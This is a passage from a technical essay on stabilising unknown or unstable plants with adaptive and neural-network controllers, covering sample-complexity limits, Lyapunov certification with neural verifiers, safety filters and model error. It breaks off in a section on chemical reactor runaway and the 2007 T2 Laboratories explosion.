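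By around 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer's model had the right number of state variables. Real plants also have fast dynamics that designers leave out, such as the lag of an actuator. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), by Charles Rohrs and three colleagues, showed that these omissions can destabilise such controllers. In their simulations, a small persistent disturbance could push the adaptive gain up until it excited the neglected dynamics.

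The crude adaptive rule from the first section, which raises the gain by 0.1x² at each step, shows both parts of this mechanism. Without disturbances, it brought a deviation of 1 on the small plant back to zero, with a final gain of about 0.73. Suppose now that the actuator responds one step late:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t−1).

The delay lowers the highest stable gain from 2.2 to 1. With the same start and again no disturbances, the gain passes 1 at the sixth step because the deviation lasts longer when the correction is delayed. The state then swings more and more widely, reaching about −45 at step 19.

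Disturbances have a similar effect even without a delay. The rule can only raise the gain, and it does so whether a deviation comes from too little control or from noise. If the disturbance is 0.1 in size with a random sign at each step, the gain rises slowly from 0.73 and passes 2.2 after roughly 1,100 steps. For most of that time the state stays within a few tenths of zero, so the plant looks well controlled until shortly before it diverges. A common remedy is a *dead zone*, in which the program stops adjusting the gain while the deviation is no larger than the disturbances alone could cause.

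### Growth while the program gathers data

So far the designer has known the plant, at least roughly, or has started with a stable controller. It is harder to stabilise an unknown, unstable plant in a single run, without a simulator or the chance to reset the plant. The state grows while the program is still observing the plant to learn how it behaves.

With one state variable, the growth is modest and even helps with learning. Suppose a program is given the form of the small plant, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), but not the value of a. To estimate a, it applies no action for one step and divides the new state by the old one. The estimate is off by at most 1/|x|, where x is the old state, because the disturbance is at most 1. At a deviation of 1, the estimate could be anywhere between 0.2 and 2.2, which is useless. At a deviation of 10, the error is at most 0.1, so an action of minus the estimate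 times the state cancels nearly all of the deviation. But with an actuator limited to 2, the plant can no longer return from a deviation of 10, so the program would have a good estimate too late to use it.

More state variables mean more steps of growth. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that no method can avoid a cost that is exponential in the number of state variables, d, in the worst case. Their construction is generous to the learning program. There are no disturbances, the program sees the whole state, and it can push every state variable directly:

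x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t).

If A were known, the program could choose u = −Ax and bring the state to zero in one step. But A is a matrix of independent random numbers, and one step reveals only what A does to one direction. Each new state has a component in a direction not yet observed, and the program cannot cancel the effect of A on that component. With high probability, the component's squared length at least doubles at every step. After d/8 steps, the state's squared length is at least 2 to the power of d/8 − 1. For a plant with 800 state variables, a state that starts at length 1 grows to a length of at least about 10¹⁵ after 100 steps.

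The result holds for every program, including those that randomise. It is weak for small plants, since with 80 variables the same formula gives a state of only about 23 after ten steps. It also depends on learning in a single run. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024) point out in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* that methods able to reset the state to zero between runs avoid this growth.

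How often a system is reset matters even when the amount of information is the same. *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026), a numerical study of learning without a starting controller, reports that a few long runs can work about as well as many short ones. In a physical plant, though, a long run can let the deviation grow far larger. If the deviation starts at 1 and grows by 20% a step, ten runs of ten steps each reach about 6, while one run of 100 steps reaches about 83 million.

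Chen and Hazan also give a method that nearly matches their lower bound. It tests the inputs one at a time, with pulses so large that each response is much larger than the disturbances and the remaining effects of earlier pulses. It calculates A and B from the responses, designs a controller, and lets the huge state decay. The pulses grow exponentially with the size of the system, and Chen and Hazan leave open whether smaller ones would work. With a real valve or rudder, the method would soon reach the actuator's limit.

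### When the data carry too little information

A plant can also be hard to learn even when its state doesn't grow fast. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues study plants in which the action reaches the important variable only through a chain of others. In their example, a variable x₁ keeps its value from step to step and accumulates noise, like the level in a tank. The action passes through a chain of intermediate variables, and each link multiplies it by a number μ below 1. The last link raises x₁ in one version of the plant and lowers it in the other. A controller that stabilises one version destabilises the other, so the program has to find out which version it is controlling. This is hard because the effect of a test action is tiny compared with the noise by the time it reaches x₁.

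The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the *controllability index* κ, the number of steps it takes before the actions can influence every direction of the state. For a probability δ of ending up with an unstable controller, and actions with a mean square of at most σ², the number N of samples has to satisfy

Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)).

The table evaluates this for μ = 0.5, δ = 5% and σ = 1.

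| Controllability index κ | Fewest samples | Time at ten samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| 5 | 243 | 24 seconds |
| 10 | about 249,000 | 7 hours |
| 15 | about 255 million | 295 days |
| 20 | about 261 billion | 826 years |

Meanwhile, x₁ accumulates noise of standard deviation 1 at every step, so after 249,000 steps its standard deviation is about 500. Doubling the size of the test actions would cut the number of samples needed to a quarter, but for κ = 20 the actions would have to be enormous.

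Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of samples grows at most exponentially with κ, so plants with a short chain are manageable. Their lower bound requires μ below 1 and uses an example in which noise enters only at x₁. If noise entered at every variable in the chain, it would itself reveal how the links behave, and it is an open question whether hard examples with such noise exist.

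### Learning only the unstable directions

Many large plants have only a few unstable directions. A reactor model may have hundreds of temperatures and concentrations, most of which settle by themselves. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu use this to avoid the worst of the growth. If a plant has n state variables but only k unstable eigenvalues, their program learns how the plant behaves in the k unstable directions and ignores the rest. It works in four stages:

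1. It applies no action for a while. The unstable part of the state soon outgrows the stable part, so the recorded states line up with the unstable directions, and a standard matrix calculation picks out the k main ones.
2. It fits a small k × k matrix to the motion in those directions.
3. It sends a pulse through each input in turn, scaled to the current size of the state, and measures the effect on the unstable directions some steps later.
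4. It designs a controller for the small system. This controller acts only once every few steps, so that the stable part has time to decay in between.

Observing for fewer steps can keep the deviation much smaller. If it grows by 20% a step, it roughly doubles in four steps but is multiplied by about 14 billion in 128. With noise, the program needs more than k steps, but Zhang, Nakahira and Qu prove that the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of stable directions. Their bound on the state before the controller takes over is exponential in roughly k log k plus the number of inputs, instead of in n. In their simulation of a plant with 128 variables, four unstable directions and three inputs, the method stabilised the plant in fewer steps than a classical adaptive controller, Chen and Hazan's method and an earlier method designed for plants without noise.

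This does not contradict Chen and Hazan's theorem, because almost all directions in their random plant are unstable. By random matrix theory, about 97.5% of the plant's eigenvalues lie outside the stable range when d is large, so k is nearly as large as n and the method saves almost nothing.

An engineer would have to check the theorem's conditions on a plant nobody has modelled. The program must be given k or an upper bound on it. The largest unstable eigenvalue times the largest stable one must be below 1 in magnitude, so if the plant has an unstable eigenvalue of 1.2, every stable one must be smaller than about 0.83. Slowly decaying variables, which are common in thermal plants, violate this condition. The bound gets worse when unstable eigenvalues lie close together, and in the worst case its exponent grows with k². The stated bound omits constants that depend on the noise and the eigenvalues,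 so it shows how the state grows with the size of the plant, but an engineer cannot compare it with a pressure rating.

A plant with many unstable directions and few inputs may be impossible to stabilize in practice, however well the controller has learned it. Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan (2026), in *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, consider plants with k separate unstable directions, each growing by at least a fixed percentage per step. With a single input, any sequence of actions that brings the state back to zero must include both very small and very large actions. If every direction grows by at least 20% a step, their formula puts the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero action at more than 1,000 for k = 100 and more than 15 million for k = 200, even for a controller that knows the plant exactly. An actuator that can deliver the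 largest action is unlikely to set the smallest one accurately, and a small error in an early action grows along with the state.

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that learning to stabilise a plant is realistic only when it has few unstable directions. They offer a method for predicting how such plants behave, but leave it to later work to turn those predictions into a stabilising controller. Their guarantee also assumes that something already keeps the plant's outputs bounded while the program learns, as when a pilot flies an unstable helicopter.

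### Fallback controllers

Software can also serve as a fallback, as the pilot does in that example. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the candidate control laws their program tries may be unstable. They recommend that the designer define a safe region of states and a trusted controller. If the state leaves the region, the trusted controller takes over, and the program heavily penalizes the candidate so that it is unlikely to be chosen again. No theorem in the paper covers this recommendation.

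Whether the advice works depends on where the region ends. On the small plant with actions of at most 2 and disturbances of at most 1, suppose the trusted controller is u = −1.2x, which brings the state back from any deviation below 5. To be sure of a return, the switch to this controller has to come at a deviation of about 1.6. At that point a bad candidate can push outwards with the full action of 2 and a disturbance can add 1, so the next deviation can reach 1.2 × 1.6 + 3, or 4.92. If the learning program were allowed to act up to 4.9, the same worst step would lead to about 8.9, and the trusted controller would take over too late. Even with the switch at 1.6, the trusted controller may need about 20 steps to bring the state back below that value if the disturbance keeps pushing outwards.

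If the vessel failed at a deviation of 3, no switching point would be low enough, because a bad action and a disturbance can move the state from zero to 3 in one step. The supervisor would have to check each action before it reaches the plant and let it through only if 1.2x + u lies between −2 and 2, which keeps the next state within 3 whatever the disturbance. For this check, the supervisor needs the coefficient 1.2, or a range for it.

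A fallback therefore solves a different problem from Chen and Hazan's. Someone who has a trusted controller and knows where it works has already stabilised the plant, and uses learning to improve its performance. A fallback can also cause the instability described at the start of this section. A supervisor that hands control back and forth is switching between two controllers, and D₁ and D₂ show that this can make the state diverge even when each controller is stable on its own. It is safer to keep the trusted controller running until the state is well inside the region, and only then return control to the learning program.

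Zheng and colleagues prove that, after learning, the mean square of the state is bounded under the learned controller, with a probability that approaches 1 as the program gathers data. The theorem covers one segment, a fixed number of steps between two updates of the controller, and the bound in the proof grows with the length of the segment. Even an unstable linear loop has such a bound over a fixed number of steps, so the theorem is of little use unless the size of the bound is known.

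## Proving a bound for a neural-network controller

An engineer can calculate an invariant set by hand for a fallback such as u = −1.2x, but for a neural network the usual approach is to look for a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state that resembles energy and falls as the loop runs. If V falls wherever the state can go, then we know, without calculating a trajectory, that the state never reaches a point where V is higher than where it started.

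### The Lyapunov conditions

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the conditions for a loop x(t+1) = g(x(t)), where g combines the plant and the controller and the rest point is zero. On an invariant set that contains the rest point, they require

V(0) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the smallest fraction of V that the loop removes per step. Under these conditions, every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the rest point. In continuous time, the last condition requires V to change along a trajectory at a rate of at most −κV(x).

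V also defines the invariant set, which is a *level set* of V, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c. The designer picks a V whose level sets are bounded, since staying in an unbounded set would not bound the state. In continuous time, a level set is invariant if V is falling at every point of its boundary, where V = c, because a trajectory can leave only through the boundary, and V would have to be steady or rising where it crosses.

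In discrete time the state jumps, so the check has to cover every state in the set, not only those on the boundary. Under x(t+1) = 3 − 3|x(t)|, for example, V = x² decreases at both ends of the range from −1 to 1, because 1 and −1 both move to 0. But 0 moves to 3, which is outside the range.

Disturbances can raise V near the rest point, where there is little of it to remove. For this case, Li and colleagues use the condition

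V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much a disturbance w can add. If ψ(w) never exceeds v, every level set with c ≥ v/κ is invariant, provided the condition holds throughout it, because (1 − κ)c + v is then at most c. From higher levels, V sinks towards v/κ, which gives an ultimate bound.

### The check on the small plant

This example uses V = x² and the network whose output is flat beyond its training data. The network's action is −0.5x for deviations up to 5 and a constant push of 2.5 towards zero for larger deviations.

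Without disturbances, a deviation of up to 5 shrinks by 30% a step, so V falls by 51%. Beyond 5, the size of the next deviation is 1.2|x| − 2.5, which is smaller than |x|, so that V falls, only if |x| is below 12.5. If the designer requires V to fall by at least 10% a step, the range ends at 9.9.

With disturbances of size 1, the worst next deviation is 0.7|x| + 1 for |x| up to 5 and 1.2|x| − 1.5 beyond that. The first expression is smaller than |x| only when |x| is above 3.33, and the second only when |x| is below 7.5. V therefore falls between 3.33 and 7.5, whatever the disturbance. The certified region extends to 7.5, and the ultimate bound is 3.33. Below 3.33, V may rise, but the next deviation is at most 0.7 × 3.33 + 1 ≈ 3.33, so it stays within the bound.

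The general condition gives the same ultimate bound. For all x and w,

(0.7x + w)² ≤ 0.7x² + (10/3)w²,

so κ is 0.3, v is 10/3, and V sinks towards 11.1, the square of 3.3. A worse choice of κ gives a correct but weaker result. With κ = 0.1, the best possible ψ yields an ultimate bound of 4.7.

With several state variables, V can be a bad choice. In the loop D₁ from the previous section, x₁ shrinks by 10% a step but adds ten times its value to x₂. The loop is stable, yet V = x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to about 101 in the first step from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The function V = 3,000x₁² + x₂² falls at every step. It equals 3,000 at that start, so x₂ can never exceed √3,000, or about 55, and its true peak is about 39. For a linear loop, a standard matrix calculation finds weights like these, but a nonlinear loop may need a V with a more complicated shape.

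### Training the controller and V together

Researchers often make V a neural network as well and train it alongside the controller. The procedure in Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, is typical:

1. Compute the best linear controller for the plant's linear approximation near the rest point, and train the controller network to imitate it.
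2. Keep that controller fixed and train V to fall along its trajectories.
3. Train both networks together on sampled states. The penalty at a state x is V(next state) − V(x) + δ if this is positive, and zero otherwise, so it vanishes where V falls by at least δ.
4. During training, search for states where V rises most, by starting from random states and moving uphill, and add them to the data.
5. Have a verifier check the whole region. If it finds violations, add them to the data and return to step 3.

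The imitation step matters because training both networks from random weights often fails. A random controller tends to make the loop unstable, and then no V can decrease along its trajectories.

Suppose a designer wants to certify the small plant for deviations up to 15, without disturbances, and starts from the flat network. The verifier might return 13, where V rises from 169 to 171.6. Training on that state could raise the push for deviations beyond 5 from 2.5 to 2.7, which is enough at 13 but not at 14, where the verifier might find the next violation. The rounds of verification and training end once the push at 15 exceeds 3. If the actuator cannot deliver more than 2, no controller works beyond 10, and the rounds would never end. The designer would see only repeated failure, which could equally mean that V has the wrong shape or that training is stuck.

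Even when V falls everywhere, the networks may be hard to verify, because training on individual states doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues recommend *certified training*, in which the verifier calculates a guaranteed bound over each small box of states and the training improves that bound directly. For a model of a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, they could verify the resulting networks five times faster.

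### How a verifier covers every state

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. If x lies between 2 and 4 on the small plant with u = −0.5x, then 1.2x lies between 2.4 and 4.8 and u between −2 and −1, so their sum lies between 0.4 and 3.8. The true range is 1.4 to 2.8. The computed range is wider because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. The check can establish that V falls only if the upper end is below 2, the smallest value of x, so it fails even though V does fall.

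Splitting the box helps. An interval from a to b passes if 1.2b − 0.5a is less than a, which means b must be less than 1.25a. Twenty-eight such intervals cover the deviations from 0.01 to 5, but no finite number reaches zero, so many proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the rest point.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, keeps track of the dependence on x. It encloses each nonlinear step of the calculation between two linear functions, then works backwards from the output to the state to get a single linear function that lies below the quantity the user wants to prove positive. A linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner, so the program can find it immediately. In the example, it would keep 0.7x as an expression, and one box would cover everything from 0.01 to 5.

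The enclosure of a ReLU unit is exact if the unit's input has the same sign throughout the box. Otherwise the enclosure is loose, and if the final bound is not positive, the program splits the box in two and computes a bound for each half. Fewer units have inputs that change sign within a smaller box, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

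Two other kinds of program do the same job:

- *Satisfiability solvers* search for a state that violates the condition. dReal, for example, repeatedly halves the region and discards every piece in which interval bounds rule out a violation. If nothing remains, the condition holds everywhere. If a piece narrower than a set tolerance remains, dReal reports it, though the violation may not be real.
- *Mixed-integer programs* look for the largest value of V(next state) − V(x) in a box, which passes if that value is negative. They describe the network exactly, with a variable that is 0 or 1 for each ReLU unit that could be off or on. Twenty undecided units have about a million on-off patterns, although a good solver can exclude most of them without trying each one.

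A verifier usually takes a box as its input, but the invariant set is a level set. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to prove that, for every x in a box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. For the flat network without disturbances, V does not fall at every deviation up to 15, but it does fall wherever it is below 144, which certifies deviations below 12. The next state has to remain in the box because the verifier checks V only there. A state that left the box could land where V is small but rising.

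All these methods need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into 16 parts gives 256 boxes for two variables, about 17 million for six and about 280 trillion for twelve. Programs that split only where necessary need far fewer boxes, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 verifiers, with alpha-beta-CROWN first. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which suits tools whose only product is a guarantee. Tools got no extra points for speed within the time limit, so the ranking reflects how many problems each could settle. The problems included image classifiers as well as control networks, so a high rank does not by itself show that a tool can certify a large controller.

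### Recent certified results

Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified controllers for two simulated systems, each with two state variables. In the first, a motor balances a pendulum upright, and the state variables are the pendulum's angle and angular speed. In the second, a vehicle follows a circle of radius 10 metres at 2 metres per second, and the state variables are its distance from the circle and its heading error. The vehicle model ignores tyre slip.

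They compared several forms of V. A *quadratic* V is a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. A *PLNet* (Polyak–Łojasiewicz network) is a neural network designed to keep V between two fixed positive multiples of ‖x‖², so V is positive for every nonzero x, and this needs no separate check. The table gives averages over five runs on a desktop computer. The areas are in radians times radians per second for the pendulum and metres times radians for the vehicle.

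| System | Form of V | Certified area at first | After expansion | Total time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 seconds |
| Pendulum | quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 seconds |
| Vehicle | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 seconds |
| Vehicle | quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 seconds |

In the first pendulum result, the verifier checked a square of area 576, but only a level set inside the square is invariant, and it covers less than a quarter of the square. To expand the square, the program checked successive rings around it, without further training, until a check failed or the checked area reached a preset size. A more flexible V does not guarantee a larger region. The PLNet did best on the pendulum, but on the vehicle the plain quadratic V ended with more than twice the PLNet's area.

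The PLNet's fixed multiples also limit how far the state can overshoot. With the settings in the table, V lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖². Because V falls over time, 0.125‖x(t)‖² can never exceed 2‖x(0)‖², so the state never exceeds four times its starting size. A certificate that proves only that the state returns to rest does not bound the overshoot.

The pendulum is easy to control, however, because its motor can exert 6 newton metres of torque, about eight times what gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. A weaker motor would shrink both the true region of attraction and the certified one. The proofs also leave out a small neighbourhood of the rest point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that the proofs therefore don't establish convergence to the rest point itself, but that under further conditions they establish convergence to its vicinity. That is enough to show that the state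 stays bounded, as long as it cannot jump out of the vicinity.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) start from measurements instead of known equations. They assume the plant's equations are a weighted sum of known terms, such as x₁ and x₁x₃, and calculate the weights from recorded states, actions and rates of change. They then train a controller and V on the fitted model and check them with dReal. Their two simulated examples, each with three state variables, are the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and an iron ball that an electromagnet holds in the air. The ball's target gap is 7 millimetres, and the region that dReal checked extends 1.5 millimetres to either side.

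Hu and colleagues also treat the neighbourhood of the rest point, which dReal cannot handle. They find a quadratic V for the linear approximation and calculate a radius within which curvature cannot invalidate it. This radius must exceed that of the ball that dReal left out. In scaled units, it is 0.83 against 0.1 for the Lorenz system, but only 0.062 against 0.04 for the magnet. The calculation needs the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, which they estimate from sampled points, so this part is not strictly a proof. For the magnet, the conclusion would fail if the true maximum were more than about 1.5 times the estimate.

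These examples have two or three state variables, and the planar quadrotor of Li and colleagues normally has six. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained networks for a fluid-like system with 64 state variables, and their evidence for stability came from simulated runs.

### Contraction

A loop is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially fast. Contraction is useful when the plant has to follow a changing reference, because the engineer does not have to find a new V for every target. Contraction also implies input-to-state stability.

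Contraction is harder to satisfy than the condition that V decreases. Under the flat network, deviations of 11 and 12 shrink to 10.7 and 11.9 in the next step, but the gap between them grows from 1 to 1.2. In ordinary distance, the loop contracts only within ±5, although it returns to rest from any deviation below 12.5. A *contraction metric*, which weights distance differently at different states, can enlarge the region where the loop contracts, and researchers train networks to find one.

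Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trained such a metric and a controller for an upright pendulum. For each box of states, his program calculated a single matrix that bounds the contraction condition from above, then checked that none of its eigenvalues was positive. Whenever all the boxes passed, he enlarged the region and continued training. In the end, the condition held for angles up to 160 degrees in either direction and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. The motor was again strong, able to exert up to four times the largest torque from gravity.

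That result does not yet bound the state. The rectangular region cannot be invariant, since a pendulum at 160 degrees that is still moving outwards leaves it at once. Davydov also sets the required rate of contraction to zero for simplicity, which only ensures that distances between trajectories do not grow. In Li and colleagues' version of the theorem, the engineer first certifies an invariant set, for example with a Lyapunov function, and then checks contraction inside it.

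### Boundedness by construction

A designer can avoid some or all of this checking by restricting the form of the networks. Hu and colleagues subtract each network's value at the rest point, as Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues did for their controller. Here, the subtraction also guarantees that V(0) = 0. They pass the action through a hyperbolic tangent, so it never exceeds the actuator's limit. The PLNet's form likewise makes V positive. Each restriction removes one condition from the list, but the verifier still has to prove that V falls.

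For a linear plant with a known stabilising controller, limiting the network's output can remove the last condition as well. If the network only adds a correction of at most 1 to u = −0.5x on the small plant, the state stays within 6.7 whatever the network has learned, as it does with a learning error of that size. This needs no verifier, and the argument works for linear plants with any number of state variables. But it assumes that the actuator can follow the command. If the action cannot exceed 2, a bad correction and a disturbance that push in the same direction make the state diverge. The limit on the correction also restricts how much learning can improve the controller, because the network can never depart far from the linear one.

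Learned models can have such a guarantee too. Ledesma Martin and Pauli describe earlier work that trains a model and V together and corrects the model wherever its prediction would make V rise. The model is then stable for any parameter values. Like the stable Koopman models of Drgoňa and colleagues, this kind of model suits only a plant known to be stable.

### Filters that override the controller

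A *safety filter* sits between the network and the actuator and changes only the actions that would endanger the bound. The network can then be of any size, because the proof concerns the filter. The usual basis is a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. In continuous time, the filter permits an action u if

rate of change of h under u ≥ −αh(x),

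for a fixed α > 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge, it may fall only slowly, and on the edge not at all, so h never becomes negative. Among the permitted actions, the filter normally applies the one nearest to the network's proposal.

In discrete time, the corresponding rule requires h to keep at least a fraction 1 − α of its value at each step. Suppose the vessel on the small plant fails at a deviation of 3, with h = 3 − |x|, α = 0.5 and disturbances of up to 1. The rule becomes |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5|x|. If the network is the bad imitator u = −0.15x, the filter does not change its actions near zero. At a deviation of 2, the filter changes the network's action from −0.3 to −0.9, and at 3, from −0.45 to −1.6. The network alone would let the state diverge, but the filter keeps it from passing 3.

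The filter works only if a permitted action exists at every state in the safe set. If the vessel failed at 6 and the actuator could not exceed 2, a state of 6 could move to 6.2 despite the strongest correction, so 6 − |x| is not a control barrier function. Li and colleagues give a way for a verifier to check this condition. They assume that the action enters the plant's equations linearly, as a force usually does, so the verifier has to try only the extreme actions. The check answers Kim's objection that safety proofs often assume a safe controller exists, at least for plants small enough to verify.

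The guarantee is also weaker than the one a falling V gives. With this filter, a network that always pushed outwards would hold the small plant at a deviation of 1, even without disturbances. The reactor would be safe but permanently one degree too hot. Like the supervisor in the previous section, the filter needs a model of the plant.

### When the plant differs from the model

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they are proved for a model of the plant. A verifier can prove that V falls at every state in a region, but the real plant may have a different coefficient, an unmodelled delay or a sensor that does not measure the whole state.

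An 8% error in the plant's coefficient can remove the whole certificate. With disturbances of size 1 and a coefficient of 1.2, the flat network's V is certain to decrease when the state's magnitude is between 3.3 and 7.5. If the coefficient is 1.25, that range shrinks to between 4 and 6, and at 1.3 there is no such range.

The recent results have gaps of this kind. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test a model that has no disturbances, gives the controller the exact state, and replaces the differential equations with steps of 0.05 seconds. The proof therefore covers the stepped approximation, which may differ from the continuous motion. Rounding creates another gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that whether a state very close to violating a condition counts as a violation can depend on the software that runs the network.

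One reply is that a certificate usually has some margin. Without disturbances, the flat network takes any state within ±7.5 to one where V is at most 42.25, which is 14 below its value at the edge. V changes by at most 15 per unit of deviation within that range, so the range stays invariant under any unmodelled push of up to 14/15, or about 0.93 (the exact limit is 1). An engineer can calculate this margin for any certified region and compare it with the errors that measurements suggest.

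A better reply is to include the error in the proof. Hu and colleagues assume a limit on the errors in their recorded rates of change and require V to fall for every set of weights consistent with the data. The proof then covers wrong weights but not missing terms. Suppose the small plant has an extra term, 0.002x³, missing from the list. Within ±5, where the data lie, this term contributes at most 0.25 per step, but even without disturbances it reduces the region from which the flat network recovers from 12.5 to about 7.8.

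When the terms in the plant's equations are unknown, researchers can fit a neural network to the plant and bound the network's error between the measured states. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 at the measured states and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.05 of a measured one. The error is then at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 everywhere, and the verifier treats it as a disturbance of up to that size. The limit of 2 remains an assumption because it must also hold where nobody has measured the plant. The number of measurements needed to cover a region this densely grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

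The simplest way to handle imperfect sensors is to treat the measurement error as another disturbance. If the flat network's measurement of x is wrong by up to 0.2, its ultimate bound rises from 3.3 to 3.7, but the edge of the certified region stays at 7.5 because the action is constant there. If the sensors miss some variables entirely, the controller needs an estimator to reconstruct them, and V has to fall for the state and the estimation error together. Lujie Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 with networks for both the controller and the estimator. Including the estimation error doubles the number of variables in the verification problem, from two to four for a plant with two state variables and from six to twelve for a plant with six.

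## Runaway in chemical, fission and fusion reactors

A proof for a learned controller is only as reliable as its model of the plant, and reactors are hardest to model in the states where errors matter most. In the small plant, a deviation grows by 20% per step, whatever its size. In a reactor, the growth rate depends on the state, because heat speeds up a chemical reaction and, in some designs, higher power speeds up nuclear fission. Engineers call this self-reinforcing growth a *runaway*.

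### Heat production against cooling

A stirred tank is a standard vessel for reactions between liquids. Reactants flow in, a stirrer keeps the contents uniform, products flow out, and coolant circulates through a jacket around the wall. Suppose the feed enters at the coolant's temperature, and let y be the number of degrees by which the contents are hotter than that. The heat balance is

C y′ = Q₀ e^(y/s) − L y.

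C is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree. Q₀ is the rate at which the reaction would produce heat at the coolant's temperature, and L is the rate at which the jacket and the outflow remove heat for each degree of difference between the contents and the coolant.

Cooling is linear because heat crosses a wall in proportion to the temperature difference. The exponential term comes from the Arrhenius law, which makes the rate of a reaction proportional to e^(−E/(RT)), where T is the absolute temperature, E is the energy molecules need to react, and R is the gas constant. Near the coolant temperature T_c, the rate grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every rise of s = RT_c²/E degrees. If E/R is 10,000 kelvins and the coolant is at 127°C (400 kelvins), s is 16 degrees, and the rate doubles about every 11 degrees.

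At a steady state, heat production equals cooling, so Q₀ = L y e^(−y/s). The right-hand side is largest at y = s, where it equals Ls/e, with e ≈ 2.718. If Q₀ is larger than Ls/e, the reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes at every temperature, and no steady state exists. The table shows this for a tank with L = 10 kilowatts per degree.

| Heat production at the coolant's temperature | Steady states, in degrees above the coolant |
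|---|---|
| 48 kW | 7.8 (stable) and 28.5 (unstable) |
| 58.9 kW | 16 only |
| 64 kW | none |

At 48 kilowatts, the tank returns to 7.8 degrees from any temperature below 28.5, so 28.5 is the edge of its region of attraction. Both steady states disappear if the cooling weakens by 18%, if a more active catalyst speeds up the reaction by 23%, or if the batch is a third larger with the same cooled surface.

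The runaway is slow at first. Suppose the tank holds three tonnes of liquid, so that C is 6,000 kilojoules per degree, and produces 64 kilowatts. Liquid that starts at the coolant's temperature takes 69 minutes to warm by 16 degrees and about 115 minutes to warm by 32. In the equation, the temperature then becomes infinite within another seven minutes, an example of finite escape.

If the cooling fails completely, the equation gives the time left as (Cs/Q₀)e^(−y/s). For the 48-kilowatt tank, this is about 20 minutes from its normal temperature and less than 10 minutes from 20 degrees above the coolant. Each additional 11 degrees in the tank's temperature halves the time left.

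A controller can raise L by opening the coolant valve, but only until the valve is fully open. If the jacket can remove at most 10 kilowatts per degree, no rule for setting the valve, learned or calculated, can bring the 48-kilowatt tank back once it passes 28.5 degrees. The operators then need another method, such as adding a chemical that stops the reaction.

### Why running out of reactant does not save the vessel

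The equation above treats the supply of reactant as unlimited. A better model adds a second state variable, the fraction a of the feed's concentration that has not yet reacted:

a′ = (1 − a)/θ − k(T)a.

Here θ is the average time the liquid spends in the tank and k(T) is the reaction rate from the Arrhenius law. Heat production is now proportional to a, so it levels off once the reaction uses up reactant as fast as it arrives.

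In this model, the temperature is bounded at every cooling setting, even with no cooling. Let B be the temperature rise if all the reactant in the feed reacted and no heat escaped. A tank that starts at the coolant's temperature, with a reactant concentration no higher than the feed's, never gets more than B degrees hotter than the coolant, because each molecule releases its heat only once. If B is 300 degrees and the coolant is at 127°C, the bound is 427°C.

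The state is therefore bounded, but that does not make the reactor safe if the vessel bursts at 250°C. Such a tank can also have a second stable steady state at a high temperature, where nearly all the reactant reacts soon after it enters. A tank operating in that state would pass a mathematical test of stability if its walls could withstand the temperature. Heating can also start a different reaction that the model does not include.

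### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007 its reactor exploded during the 175th batch, killing four people and injuring 32. The US Chemical Safety Board reconstructed the accident in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

T2 charged its reactor once per batch, so no outflow carried heat away. In the first step, sodium metal reacted with an organic liquid in the solvent diglyme. Operators heated the mixture to about 149°C, turned off the heating and let the reaction warm the vessel further. At about 182°C they were supposed to start cooling the vessel by letting water boil in its jacket.

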